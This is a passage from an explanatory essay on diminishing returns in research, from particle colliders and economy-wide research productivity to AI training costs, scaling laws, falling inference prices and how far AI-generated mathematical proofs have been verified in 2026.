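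*Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research* (2001) tested this principle on nineteenth-century physics and mathematics by counting first-rate contributors instead of discoveries. Wagner-Döbler found roughly logarithmic returns in mature fields and milder diminishing returns, closer to a square root, in young ones. The returns also fluctuated widely. Cotton-Barratt doubts that counting contributors is a good measure of progress.

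In this study, mathematics showed the same pattern as physics. Mathematicians need no colliders, so instruments can't be the whole explanation. Cotton-Barratt proposes a more general explanation, in which a field contains many separate problems whose costs range over several orders of magnitude. Returns will be roughly logarithmic if researchers solve the cheapest problems first and there are about as many problems costing between $1 million and $10 million as between $10 million and $100 million.

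### Could a new accelerator method reset the costs?

New methods have produced large gains before. Firing one of the LHC's 6.8 TeV beams at a stationary proton would make only about 0.11 TeV available for creating new particles, compared with 13.6 TeV when two beams collide. Larger magnets could hardly have matched this 120-fold gain. Shiltsev thinks colliding beams still have some potential but that progress with them has slowed considerably.

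Muons, heavier relatives of the electron, are one alternative. They radiate far less energy than electrons when their path bends, so a ring can take them to high energies. Shiltsev's formula gives a cost of about $13 billion for a 6 TeV muon collider and $23.5 billion for a 3 TeV linear electron collider, which makes the linear collider almost four times as expensive per TeV. But muons decay within about two microseconds at rest, and nobody has yet shown that a muon collider would work.

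Plasma acceleration, a more ambitious approach, pushes particles with the electric fields in the wake of a laser pulse or particle beam. In principle, these fields are strong enough to accelerate particles to 100 TeV within 10 km. Shiltsev calculates that such a machine would cost $10 billion if β were about $0.6 billion. In 2014 the technology was at least 30 to 100 times too expensive.

Even at that price, costs would rise again with the next tenfold step in energy. Under the same formula, reaching 1,000 TeV would cost about $23 billion, even with the same tunnel and power supply. Cutting β to about a third offsets the added cost of roughly one tenfold increase in energy, so physicists would need another breakthrough of that size for each further step.

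## Are ideas getting harder to find across the economy?

Ideas are getting harder to find in the sense that it takes more and more researchers to keep the economy growing at the same percentage rate. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern almost everywhere they looked, which suggests that drugs and colliders are not exceptions. Their best-known example is Moore's Law. Doubling the density of transistors on a computer chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

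Other economists accept most of these figures but dispute what they mean. Some think researchers have become less able on average. Others think that ideas are as easy to find as ever and that something else is holding back growth.

### Growth divided by researchers

Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of a technology divided by the number of researchers working on it. If 100 researchers once improved a product by 2% a year and it now takes 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved.

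"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures research effort by the number of "effective researchers" that R&D spending could hire, rather than by the number actually employed. It calculates this by dividing R&D spending by the average income of American men with a college degree. Researchers who earn less count for less, so hiring less able researchers adds less to measured effort.

Many growth models assume that a constant number of researchers can produce constant percentage growth. If so, research productivity should stay flat over time.

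Research productivity in chips has clearly fallen. In a 2017 version of "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", Bloom and colleagues added up the research budgets of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, using patents to estimate how much of each conglomerate's research concerned semiconductors. They found that the effective number of researchers increased 18-fold from 1971 to 2014, while chip density kept doubling about every two years. Research productivity therefore fell 18-fold, or 6.8% a year. Narrower and broader definitions of chip research give declines of between 8-fold and 26-fold. For Intel alone the decline is 347-fold, but Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the company's own growth.

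"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures technology in the US economy by total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It measures research effort by investment in "intellectual property products", mostly R&D but also software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, this effort rose 23-fold, while TFP growth fell by a little under half. These changes imply that research productivity fell 41-fold, or a little over 5% a year. At that rate, the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

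TFP is an imperfect measure of ideas, since it also rises when workers and capital move to better-run firms. The US figures leave out foreign research, although the blog Nintil cites a 2020 follow-up by Boeing and Hünermund that found a similar decline outside the United States.

### Crops, health and firms

Economy-wide figures could mislead for another reason. Suppose 100 researchers improve one product by 2% a year. The economy then expands to ten products, each with 100 researchers and each improving by 2% a year. The number of researchers has risen tenfold and growth is unchanged, so research productivity seems to have fallen by 90%, even though research on each product is as productive as before. Several economists proposed this explanation in the late 1990s. Bloom and colleagues tested it by studying individual products.

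American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015. For corn, research on better seeds grew 23-fold from 1969 to 2009, while the productivity of that research fell 52-fold. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces that fall to 12-fold. With the same broader definition, research productivity for cotton rises by 1.3% a year instead of falling. The size of the decline therefore depends heavily on which research is counted.

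In medicine, the drug approval data in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" show a milder version of Eroom's law, with a partial recovery after 2007. For cancer and heart disease, the paper estimates the years of life saved as death rates fell and divides them by the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, this ratio rose until the mid-1980s, then fell from more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people for each trial to just over one in 2006. Research in a field can evidently get easier before it gets harder. But published trials are a rough measure of effort, because doctors may have begun to run and publish trials on questions they would once have settled informally.

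"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines publicly traded firms that report R&D, using growth in sales, employment or market value to measure ideas. Research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average across these samples, and more than 85% of the firms observed for at least three decades showed a decline on the sales measure. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because successful firms tend to grow more slowly as they mature, even if their researchers are as inventive as before.

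| Field | Period | Yearly change in research productivity | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930–2015 | −5.3% | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | −6.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −9.9% | 7.2 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | −6.2% | 4.5 |
| Cotton, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −3.4% | 2.5 |
| Cotton, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | +1.3% | −0.9 |
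| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | −6.1% | 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | −3.5% | – |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | −7.2% | – |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | −11.1% | 1.1 |

The last column measures how quickly progress gets harder as technology advances. It is blank for health because progress there wasn't measured as a percentage growth rate.

### Why should constant growth be the benchmark?

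In *Should-Read*, a short comment on the working paper, the economist Brad DeLong (2017) accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by the paper's definition but doubts that that definition is the right way to look at the matter.

Chips show how much the definition of research productivity matters. If transistor density doubles every two years, it grows by a factor of about three million in 43 years. A 35% improvement in 2014 therefore added about three million times as many transistors to a chip of a given size as one in 1971. It took only 18 times as many researchers, so productivity measured as transistors added per researcher rose by a factor of more than 150,000.

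Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title for "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" They usually measure progress as percentage growth, but for cancer and heart disease they count years of life saved, because life expectancy tends to rise in a straight line.

Across the wider economy, however, research productivity has fallen sharply even when measured by absolute gains instead of percentage growth. TFP grew about 1.5% a year, so it only tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. A 41-fold fall in percentage growth per researcher is therefore still a roughly 14-fold fall in the absolute gain per researcher. DeLong's objection, though strong for chips, is much weaker for the economy as a whole. Percentage growth is also the natural measure for judging whether an exponential trend can continue.

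### The research equation

Economists summarise these records with the equation that Jones introduced in 1995:

dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

As before, A is the level of technology. R is research effort and δ is a constant that sets the scale. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ·R^λ·A^(−β).

The exponent λ reflects how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Doubling the number of researchers doubles their combined output if λ = 1, but raises it by only 68% if λ = 0.75, perhaps because two teams race for the same patent or make the same discovery. Bloom and colleagues assume λ = 1 in their main estimates. They note that economists have no consensus on the value of λ, and that duplication may matter less if research expands gradually than if it doubles within a year.

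The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a given research effort produces by 2^β. At β = 0, research productivity never falls. At β = 1, it halves with each doubling of A, so each researcher's absolute contribution stays the same. That contribution rises with A when β is below 1, as it is for chips, and falls when β is above 1, as it is for the economy, which is why DeLong's question changes the result only for chips.

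With λ = 1, the estimate of β is the rate at which research productivity falls divided by the rate at which technology grows. For chips, that is 6.8% divided by 35%, or about 0.2. For the economy, it is about 5% divided by 1.5%, or more than 3.

Research productivity has fallen faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, even though chips have a far smaller β, because chip technology improves so quickly. Each doubling of density makes ideas only slightly harder to find, but density has doubled more than 20 times since 1971. Demand for better chips was strong enough that companies kept paying for the extra researchers needed.

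The spread in β matters when forecasting AI from past data. Each doubling of technology raises the effort needed for the same growth rate by 15% if β is 0.2, but more than tenfold if β is 3.4. A forecaster who models AI on chips will therefore be far more optimistic than one who models it on the whole economy, although both estimates come from the same study and equation.

Some of this spread comes from the choice of units. Transistor density is an engineering measure, while TFP measures economic output. If a chip's usefulness grows only with the square root of its density, then usefulness grows half as fast as density, and β for the same research record is 0.4 instead of 0.2. A β for AI would likewise depend on whether A stands for computing efficiency, test scores or economic value.

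The estimates also depend on λ. If λ were 0.5, duplication would explain half of the fall in chip research productivity and β would drop to 0.1. The ratio λ/β would still be about 5, because with steady growth it equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort. Historical data therefore constrain this ratio much more tightly than they constrain either exponent.

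### Have researchers become less able?

Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, dispute the equation's assumption that every unit of research effort is equally good. The share of American workers in research has roughly tripled since the 1960s. If the most able people were already researchers, this expansion must have brought in less able ones.

Nobody has a direct measure of research ability over that period, so Ekerdt and Wu infer it from earnings. People who moved out of research earned less than researchers who stayed, from which they conclude that a person on the borderline between research and another job is a weaker researcher than average. They build this into a model in which people choose whether to attend college and then whether to do research. The model implies that researchers' average ability fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly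 because many more people went to college.

Bloom and colleagues thought they had largely dealt with this problem by dividing research spending by the average income of graduates, because less able researchers earn less. But if graduates as a group have become less able, their average income understates what a graduate of constant ability would earn, so measured research effort rises too fast. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and got similar results using GDP per person instead, though that measure doesn't correct for a change in the ability of researchers themselves.

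In a 2026 appendix, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that doesn't depend on earnings. They compare two national surveys of young Americans, begun in 1979 and 1997, that used the same kind of aptitude test. Those who became scientists and engineers had lower and more spread-out scores in the later survey, while other workers' scores did not change in this way. Inventors who received their first patent in the 2010s also got about 43% fewer citations per year of patents than those who started in the 1980s, after adjusting for patent year.

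The patent evidence has another plausible explanation, which the paper acknowledges. New inventors may have more to learn before they can contribute, which would make them less productive even if they were just as able as earlier inventors. In that case, the decline would be evidence that ideas are getting harder to find.

Ekerdt and Wu's correction is large, but most of the decline remains. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity in the US economy fell eightfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. If average ability halved, productivity per unit of ability still fell about fourfold. In a later version of their paper, Ekerdt and Wu likewise estimate that the adjusted decline is half of what earlier studies found.

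The correction matters more for forecasts, because falling ability is a temporary drag that should end once the share of workers in research stops rising, whereas a high β is permanent. Separating the two makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high in the models Ekerdt and Wu consider. Since predicted growth is inversely proportional to β, this is equivalent to cutting β by nearly half. The distinction also matters for automated research, because adding copies of an AI system does not lower average ability.

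### More patents, but less growth

Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, measure ideas by counting patents rather than inferring them from growth. They followed the patenting of all US firms over 45 years and found that patents per unit of R&D had risen. The link between a firm's patent growth and its productivity growth stayed fairly steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents don't explain declined.

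In an earlier version of the study, Fort and colleagues found little evidence of a decline in high-quality patents. The steady link between patents and productivity also suggests that patents have not become worthless. Both findings help answer the objection that firms may now patent more trivial inventions.

If they are right, the slowdown has causes outside the laboratory. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests ideas may have become harder to sell. Bloom and colleagues themselves mention that established firms may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position, which would take effort but add little to growth.

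Yet Fort and colleagues' results are compatible with diminishing returns in the research equation. They relate growth in productivity to growth in patents, so a firm that wants steady productivity growth has to produce more patents every year. Even if the cost of each patent stays the same, the firm's research budget must keep rising. Patents per researcher can therefore stay steady while productivity growth per researcher falls. The two studies differ mainly in what they call an "idea", although Fort and colleagues give good reason to doubt that harder research explains the whole slowdown in growth.

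### Are papers and patents less disruptive?

In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk used citations to look for a change in the kind of discoveries researchers make. They scored 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents on an index from −1 to 1. A paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it without citing the older works it built on, which suggests that it replaced them. It scores close to −1 if later papers usually cite it alongside those older works. The average score for papers fell by more than 90% between 1945 and 2010, and patents showed a similar trend.

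However, the number of highly disruptive works stayed roughly constant while the total number of papers grew enormously. Rescher described this pattern for first-rate discoveries.

In 2024, Holst and colleagues attributed the decline in the average largely to gaps in the data. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show that later papers cite the same sources, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such entries are more common among older papers, often because the database failed to record their references.

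A few papers with no recorded references can distort the average, because each scores 1. Suppose ordinary papers always score 0.02, but 10% of old papers and 1% of new ones have no recorded references. The average falls from 0.118 to 0.030, a drop of about 75%, even though the science hasn't changed.

Park, Leahey and Funk replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains after excluding these papers. The original 90% figure is no longer reliable, and the size of any real decline is unsettled. Even a real decline would be only indirect evidence of diminishing returns, since a paper that extends a correct theory can be valuable without displacing earlier work.

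### Has AI made research more productive?

AI tools seem to have increased the number of papers that scientists write, but this doesn't show that science is advancing faster. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers published between 1980 and 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics studied narrowed by 4.63%.

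AI may not have caused the threefold difference, since productive scientists may adopt new tools sooner and large laboratories may find it easier to use them. Papers are also a doubtful measure of progress. Bloom and colleagues counted medical papers as research effort, not as output. By their measure, if it took three times as many papers to achieve the same improvement in health, research productivity would have fallen by two-thirds.

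The narrowing of topics is small, but it could affect λ. AI works best where data are plentiful, so scientists who use similar tools may crowd into the same questions and duplicate each other's work. More research effort would then yield less progress than the growth in papers suggests.

AI can also draw scientists towards neglected questions. AlphaFold2, an AI system from Google DeepMind, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Hill and Stein (2026) found that after its release, basic research on proteins with previously unknown structures increased relative to research on proteins whose structures were already known. AlphaFold2 supplied data where there had been none, which may explain why it broadened research instead of narrowing it.

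Economic theory doesn't settle which effect will be stronger. Bazzichi and colleagues model firms that choose between combining similar ideas, which is easier, and combining distant ones, which is riskier but pays more. AI makes distant combinations easier to find, but it also helps competitors, so each invention is profitable for less time before another replaces it. In their model, a little automation can push firms towards radical research, while a lot can push them back towards small improvements. Overall growth may still rise because inventions come more often. Joshua Gans finds nearly the opposite in his models, where modestly capable AI favours incremental work and only very capable AI encourages novel research.

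The comparison of paper counts and the AlphaFold2 study show that AI is changing how much scientists publish and what they work on. But neither divides scientific progress by the total effort behind it, including the cost of the AI itself, so they can't yet show whether AI has slowed or reversed the decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues measured.

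## What does each step in AI capability cost?

The cost of training a frontier AI model more than triples every year, while the price of matching an existing model's performance falls by almost half every quarter. Particle colliders show the same two trends, but both are much slower.

### Training costs

Companies train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers inside it until it predicts text well. The number of calculations this takes is the model's training compute. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates in *Trends in AI* (2026) that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year.

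Better chips explain most of the difference. Since 2023, the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown about 49% a year, so using five times as much computing power each year would raise costs about 3.4-fold. If costs keep growing 3.5-fold a year, a company that spends $100 million training a model now will spend over $4 billion training its successor in three years.

An earlier estimate was lower. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. According to a summary by Cottier and colleagues, these costs include energy and a share of the price of the chips, for the final training run only. Growth may have sped up since then, but the two estimates cover different years and may not count costs in the same way.

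AI companies also pay for experiments, failed runs and serving customers. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. It estimates that this spending grows fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score per model, gives a rough idea of how much capability the money buys. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. If training costs grew 3.5-fold a year over the same period, each extra point raised the cost of a training run by about 9%, and ten points raised it 2.4-fold. This is Rescher's pattern again, in which costs multiply with each equal step in progress, although which steps count as equal depends on how Epoch AI chose to scale the index.

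Companies cannot keep increasing training compute in all the ways they have so far. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer training runs. It expects runs to stop getting longer around 2027, because runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, half as fast as frontier training compute. The largest training runs can grow faster than chip sales only temporarily, by using a growing share of the world's chips.

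Experts disagree about when these limits will matter. Epoch AI thinks its main trends will probably continue through 2030. A panel of 12 experts is more pessimistic (Constantin 2026, *Stanford AI100 report*). They think frontier compute already costs too much and new high-quality data are running short, and they expect the next advances to come from better algorithms, smaller models and more time to reason.

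### The scaling paradox

AI companies were willing to spend so much because they could predict roughly what larger models would achieve. A language model's "loss" measures how badly it predicts text. For each word, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next, and researchers average this over a large body of text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers found that loss L falls as a power of training compute C:

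L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Such relationships are called scaling laws. With an exponent of −0.05, ten times as much compute cuts the loss by only 11%. Halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. Even if compute grew fivefold every year, that increase would take more than eight years.

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), Toby Ord asks why AI scaling impressed so many people when accuracy improves so little for the compute added. If accuracy is the inverse of loss, the compute required rises with the 20th power of accuracy. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it required rose so steeply. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each clearly better than the model before, but each took about 70 times as much compute, and in most fields people would expect a visible improvement from such an increase in resources.

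Ord argues that AI progress has been impressive per year but not per dollar. Companies started from such small training runs that they could increase spending thousands of times over, and the possible rewards were large enough to justify it. The scaling laws made the returns predictable, though not necessarily good. Ord told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that halving the error once more would take another million times as much compute, and that the halving after that is probably out of reach.

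The original power law may even overstate the gains from scale. Ord points out that in the later Chinchilla study, loss fell more slowly at large scales than a power law predicts. Some slowing is inevitable because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss.

Scaling therefore had diminishing returns from the start. In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern thinks people should use the phrase only when results are worse than the known power law predicts. His usage is better for spotting a change in the trend. Diminishing returns in the usual sense persisted through the years of rapid progress, so they alone can't show that progress is about to slow.

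### Why a small fall in loss can matter

Loss is an average over all the words in a text, and few of those words test difficult abilities. Suppose one word in a thousand is the answer to a hard question. A weak model gives the right answer a probability of 1 in 1,000, so its loss on that word is 6.9. A better model gives it a probability of one half, for a loss of 0.7. Averaged over all thousand words, the loss falls by about 0.006. If the average loss was 3, that is a drop of only 0.2%, yet the share of such questions answered correctly has risen from almost none to half.

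Small errors also add up over long tasks. If a task has 500 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets 1% of steps wrong will succeed 0.7% of the time. Halving the error rate raises its success rate about twelvefold, to 8%.

These examples show that ability can rise much faster than loss falls, but not that it must. A fall of 0.2% spread evenly over all thousand words might produce no noticeable new ability, and the scaling law doesn't determine which words a model gets better at predicting. Ord accepts that the real-world benefits of AI may scale much better than its error does. He adds that if profits rise more than in proportion to spending, that would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can.

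### Shrinking gains on a test with a maximum score

Test scores can have the opposite problem, because a large improvement looks small when a model is already near the maximum. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) overlooks this when it infers diminishing returns from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic subjects. It reports that yearly research spending on AI rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025.

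No model can score more than 100% on MMLU, so the gains had to shrink eventually. Suppose a model starts at 50% and its odds of answering correctly double every year. Its score rises to 67%, 80%, 89%, 94% and 97%, for yearly gains of 16.7, 13.3, 8.9, 5.2 and 2.9 points. These gains shrink about as much as El Louadi's, even though the odds grow exponentially. Shrinking gains on MMLU are therefore no evidence that AI progress slowed, though this example doesn't prove that progress was steady.

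The spending figures are also weak evidence, because they come from several market-research firms and cover far more than attempts to raise MMLU scores. El Louadi presents his other chart as showing an "observed" fall in loss with no sign of acceleration, but he calculated that line from the growth of compute and the 2020 power law, so it can't show whether progress has departed from that law. He is right that frontier AI is getting more expensive, but Epoch AI's training costs are much better evidence for it.

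### The price of a fixed capability

*The Plunging Price of Thought*, a September 2026 report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, measures how quickly the price of a fixed level of AI performance falls. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* summarises the report. For each score on five tests of mathematics, science and games, Emberson and Roodman found the cheapest model that could reach it at each date and calculated what that model cost to run, accounting for the number of tokens (word fragments) it used. The price fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

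Some prices fell much faster. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* reports that the cost of scoring 81% on GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level science, fell 725-fold in less than 18 months, from $0.30 to $0.0004 per question. Prices generally fell by 50–52% a quarter for mathematics and 39–43% for games.

The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a new level. On average, it drops by 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter two years later (less than fivefold a year), though only three of the five tests show this slowdown clearly. Emberson and Roodman suggest, without testing it, that the first company to reach a level can charge a high price until competitors catch up. If so, part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than cheaper technology.

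The estimate has other weaknesses. It covers only three years, companies may train models specifically for well-known tests, and real customers don't switch to the cheapest model every week. Cheaper inputs also don't guarantee cheaper results. The price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year from 2001 to 2025, faster than the price of computing fell in the twentieth century, but drugs did not become cheaper to discover.

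Falling prices may also make it harder to pay for the next training run. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* argues that AI companies will struggle to make large profits if each lead over competitors is brief. A company would then have to earn back a rapidly growing training cost before its prices collapse.

### Why efficiency estimates differ

Prices fall partly because algorithms become more efficient, needing less computing power to reach a given level of performance. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates of how fast this efficiency grows. Epoch AI found that the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that it grows about fourfold a year.

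The third estimate, about threefold, is based on prices. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that the price of a given test score falls 5- to 10-fold a year. To remove the effect of changing profit margins, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at models that anyone can download and run. They then divided the fall in price by the fall in hardware prices. Their estimate concerns the computing power needed to run a model, whereas Epoch AI's concerns the power needed to train one.

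Estimates of "catch-up" progress compare the first models to reach a given level of ability with later ones that reach it using less training compute. The highest estimates put the reduction at 60-fold a year. Later developers can copy known methods and train small models on the answers of larger ones. The estimates are also sensitive to a few inefficient early models, and they omit many commercial models because developers don't disclose the training compute.

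Much of the gap between 3 and 60 may depend on when the fall in price is measured. With the 49% yearly improvement in chips removed, Emberson and Roodman's prices fall about 50-fold a year just after a model reaches a new level, but only about threefold a year two years later. This comparison is rough, since prices include profit margins and a model that is cheap to run isn't always cheap to train. Still, it suggests that the highest estimates mostly measure how quickly other developers can catch up, so they may not apply to the company with the best model, which has nobody to copy.

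Estimates based only on prices vary even more. Epoch AI previously found that the price per token for a fixed level of performance fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the performance level. Price per token is a poor measure when newer models use many more tokens to answer the same question.

Even at the low estimates, efficiency gains greatly reduce the cost of progress. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold yearly increase in compute. Under the 2020 scaling law, this would halve the loss in about five years, compared with more than eight with compute growth alone.

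Some efficiency gains depend on scale. A new method that changes only the constant in the scaling law saves the same share of compute for every model, while one that improves the exponent saves a larger share as models get larger. Suppose two designs perform equally well at some small scale, but from there the loss falls with compute C as C^(−0.05) for the old design and as C^(−0.06) for the new one. To match the old design, the new one needs a tenth of the compute at a million times that scale and a hundredth at a trillion times.

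Ord thinks that algorithmic refinements have lowered only the constant. But the switch from older recurrent networks to transformers, the design behind today's language models, seems to have helped large models more than small ones. This difference doesn't show up in a single yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and it is unsettled how much of the total gain depends on scale. If much of it does, part of what looks like better algorithms is a benefit of larger training runs, and that part would shrink if spending stopped growing. It would also be harder for efficiency gains to lead to further efficiency gains.

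### Running costs

Training is no longer the only large expense, because recent models often solve hard problems by reasoning at length. Gundlach and colleagues note that running a leading model on a single test can cost thousands of dollars. Ord told 80,000 Hours that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 used a great deal of computing power on puzzles he thinks a person would solve for under $5.

Ord expects this burden to last. Developers now train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and he argues that it mainly helps models make good use of longer answers. A company then pays for the extra length every time someone uses the model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls fast and that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. The reply is convincing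 for existing abilities, but anyone who wants the newest ones still pays the high initial price.

Costs can also rise because models are doing longer tasks. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compared the cost of AI's successful attempts with what people would charge for the same work. AI succeeded less often at longer tasks, but when it did succeed, the cost was more likely to stay below a given fraction of the human cost.

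### The cost of solving a mathematical problem

Mathematics offers a fairly clean way to measure the cost of a discovery, because a proof is either correct or not. Paul Erdős, a twentieth-century mathematician, posed hundreds of problems, and many remain open. For a test of 68 conjectures, Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who catalogues the problems, chose the ones he considered most interesting and difficult. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that a model has one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. It must prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets software check every step of a proof.

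Epoch AI ran five models, and only a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved anything. It disproved one conjecture for $218 and proved another for $247. But the whole run cost about $20,000, or about $10,000 per solution including failures.

Epoch AI accidentally let Astra spend about twice the intended limit per attempt. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI used those of an older model, which were about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. The extra money led to one more solution, which cost $405 and is not counted in the official score. With a limit of about $550, the three solutions would have cost about $12,000 each.

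Spending much more brought a worse return. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that further attempts, often with larger budgets, raised the total to five solved conjectures for over $220,000, or about $44,000 each. The attempts were not systematic, and some of the money went on solving the same problems again, including one that Astra solved six times. Returns may therefore diminish less steeply than these figures suggest.

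Translating a proof into Lean also adds to the cost. In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in an 18-page argument, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep known result from scratch. A model's budget could therefore run out after it finds a correct proof but before it finishes the translation.

AI companies' own announcements are a poor guide to cost per discovery. Adamczewski and Bloom note that companies announce successes but not failures, and often don't disclose how much computing they used. OpenAI put the cost of ten results it announced in August at roughly $2,000. That figure is hard to compare with Epoch AI's $10,000 per solution if it leaves out failed attempts. The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent "millions of dollars" on computing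 for that single problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. The company had its model attempt all six unsolved Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each.

Such prices can also go out of date within weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs.

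### Which of the 2026 results are verified?

A Lean check is strong evidence that a proof is correct, but someone still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the real problem. In Epoch AI's tests, the proofs for Astra's five solutions passed an independent checker, and Thomas Bloom selected or reviewed the formal statements. Mathematicians have also formalised the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude to find an explicit counterexample to the three-dimensional Jacobian conjecture, and anyone can check it by calculation.

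The ten results that OpenAI announced on 1 August included three more Erdős problems, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). The results came with Lean proofs. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that the proofs looked good so far but might not prove everything OpenAI claimed.

In September, OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem as a paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), and a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the two do not match. Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem, so the result probably stands, but the paper is not a reliable account of the proof. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions and a disproof of the Exponential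 Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how fast algorithms can be. Experts were still studying both at the end of that month.

The company's other October claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five physicists chosen by OpenAI said on 10 November that the Lean proof correctly shows that the theory is mathematically sound. This is only half of the Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI had not released the 1,147-page written proof, and the physicists do not claim to understand it fully.

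On 20 November, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Reports conflict on whether outsiders have verified the proof. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* says that Lean specialists have certified it. Three days later, Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* said that nobody outside the team had reported confirming that the formal statement matches the actual hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result on the same day as the Riemann proof. It had less support because no outsider had checked it and its proof depends on a numerical certificate that they had not yet released.

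## Do rising research costs imply a ceiling?

Rising research costs do not imply a ceiling. In the research equation that economists fit to chips, crops and the wider economy, rising costs slow progress but never stop it. An argument that a technology will level off needs a further premise, such as a physical limit. Historians, forecasters and philosophers have proposed several such premises. Some are sound, but these mostly show that growth must slow or that a ceiling exists, and seldom show how high it is.

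### Constant research effort

Suppose that research effort R stays constant in the research equation, dA/dt = δ·R^λ·A^(1−β), where β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Multiplying both sides by β·A^(β−1) turns the left side into the speed at which A^β rises, and A drops out of the right side:

d(A^β)/dt = β·δ·R^λ

Everything on the right is now constant, so A^β rises in a straight line over time.

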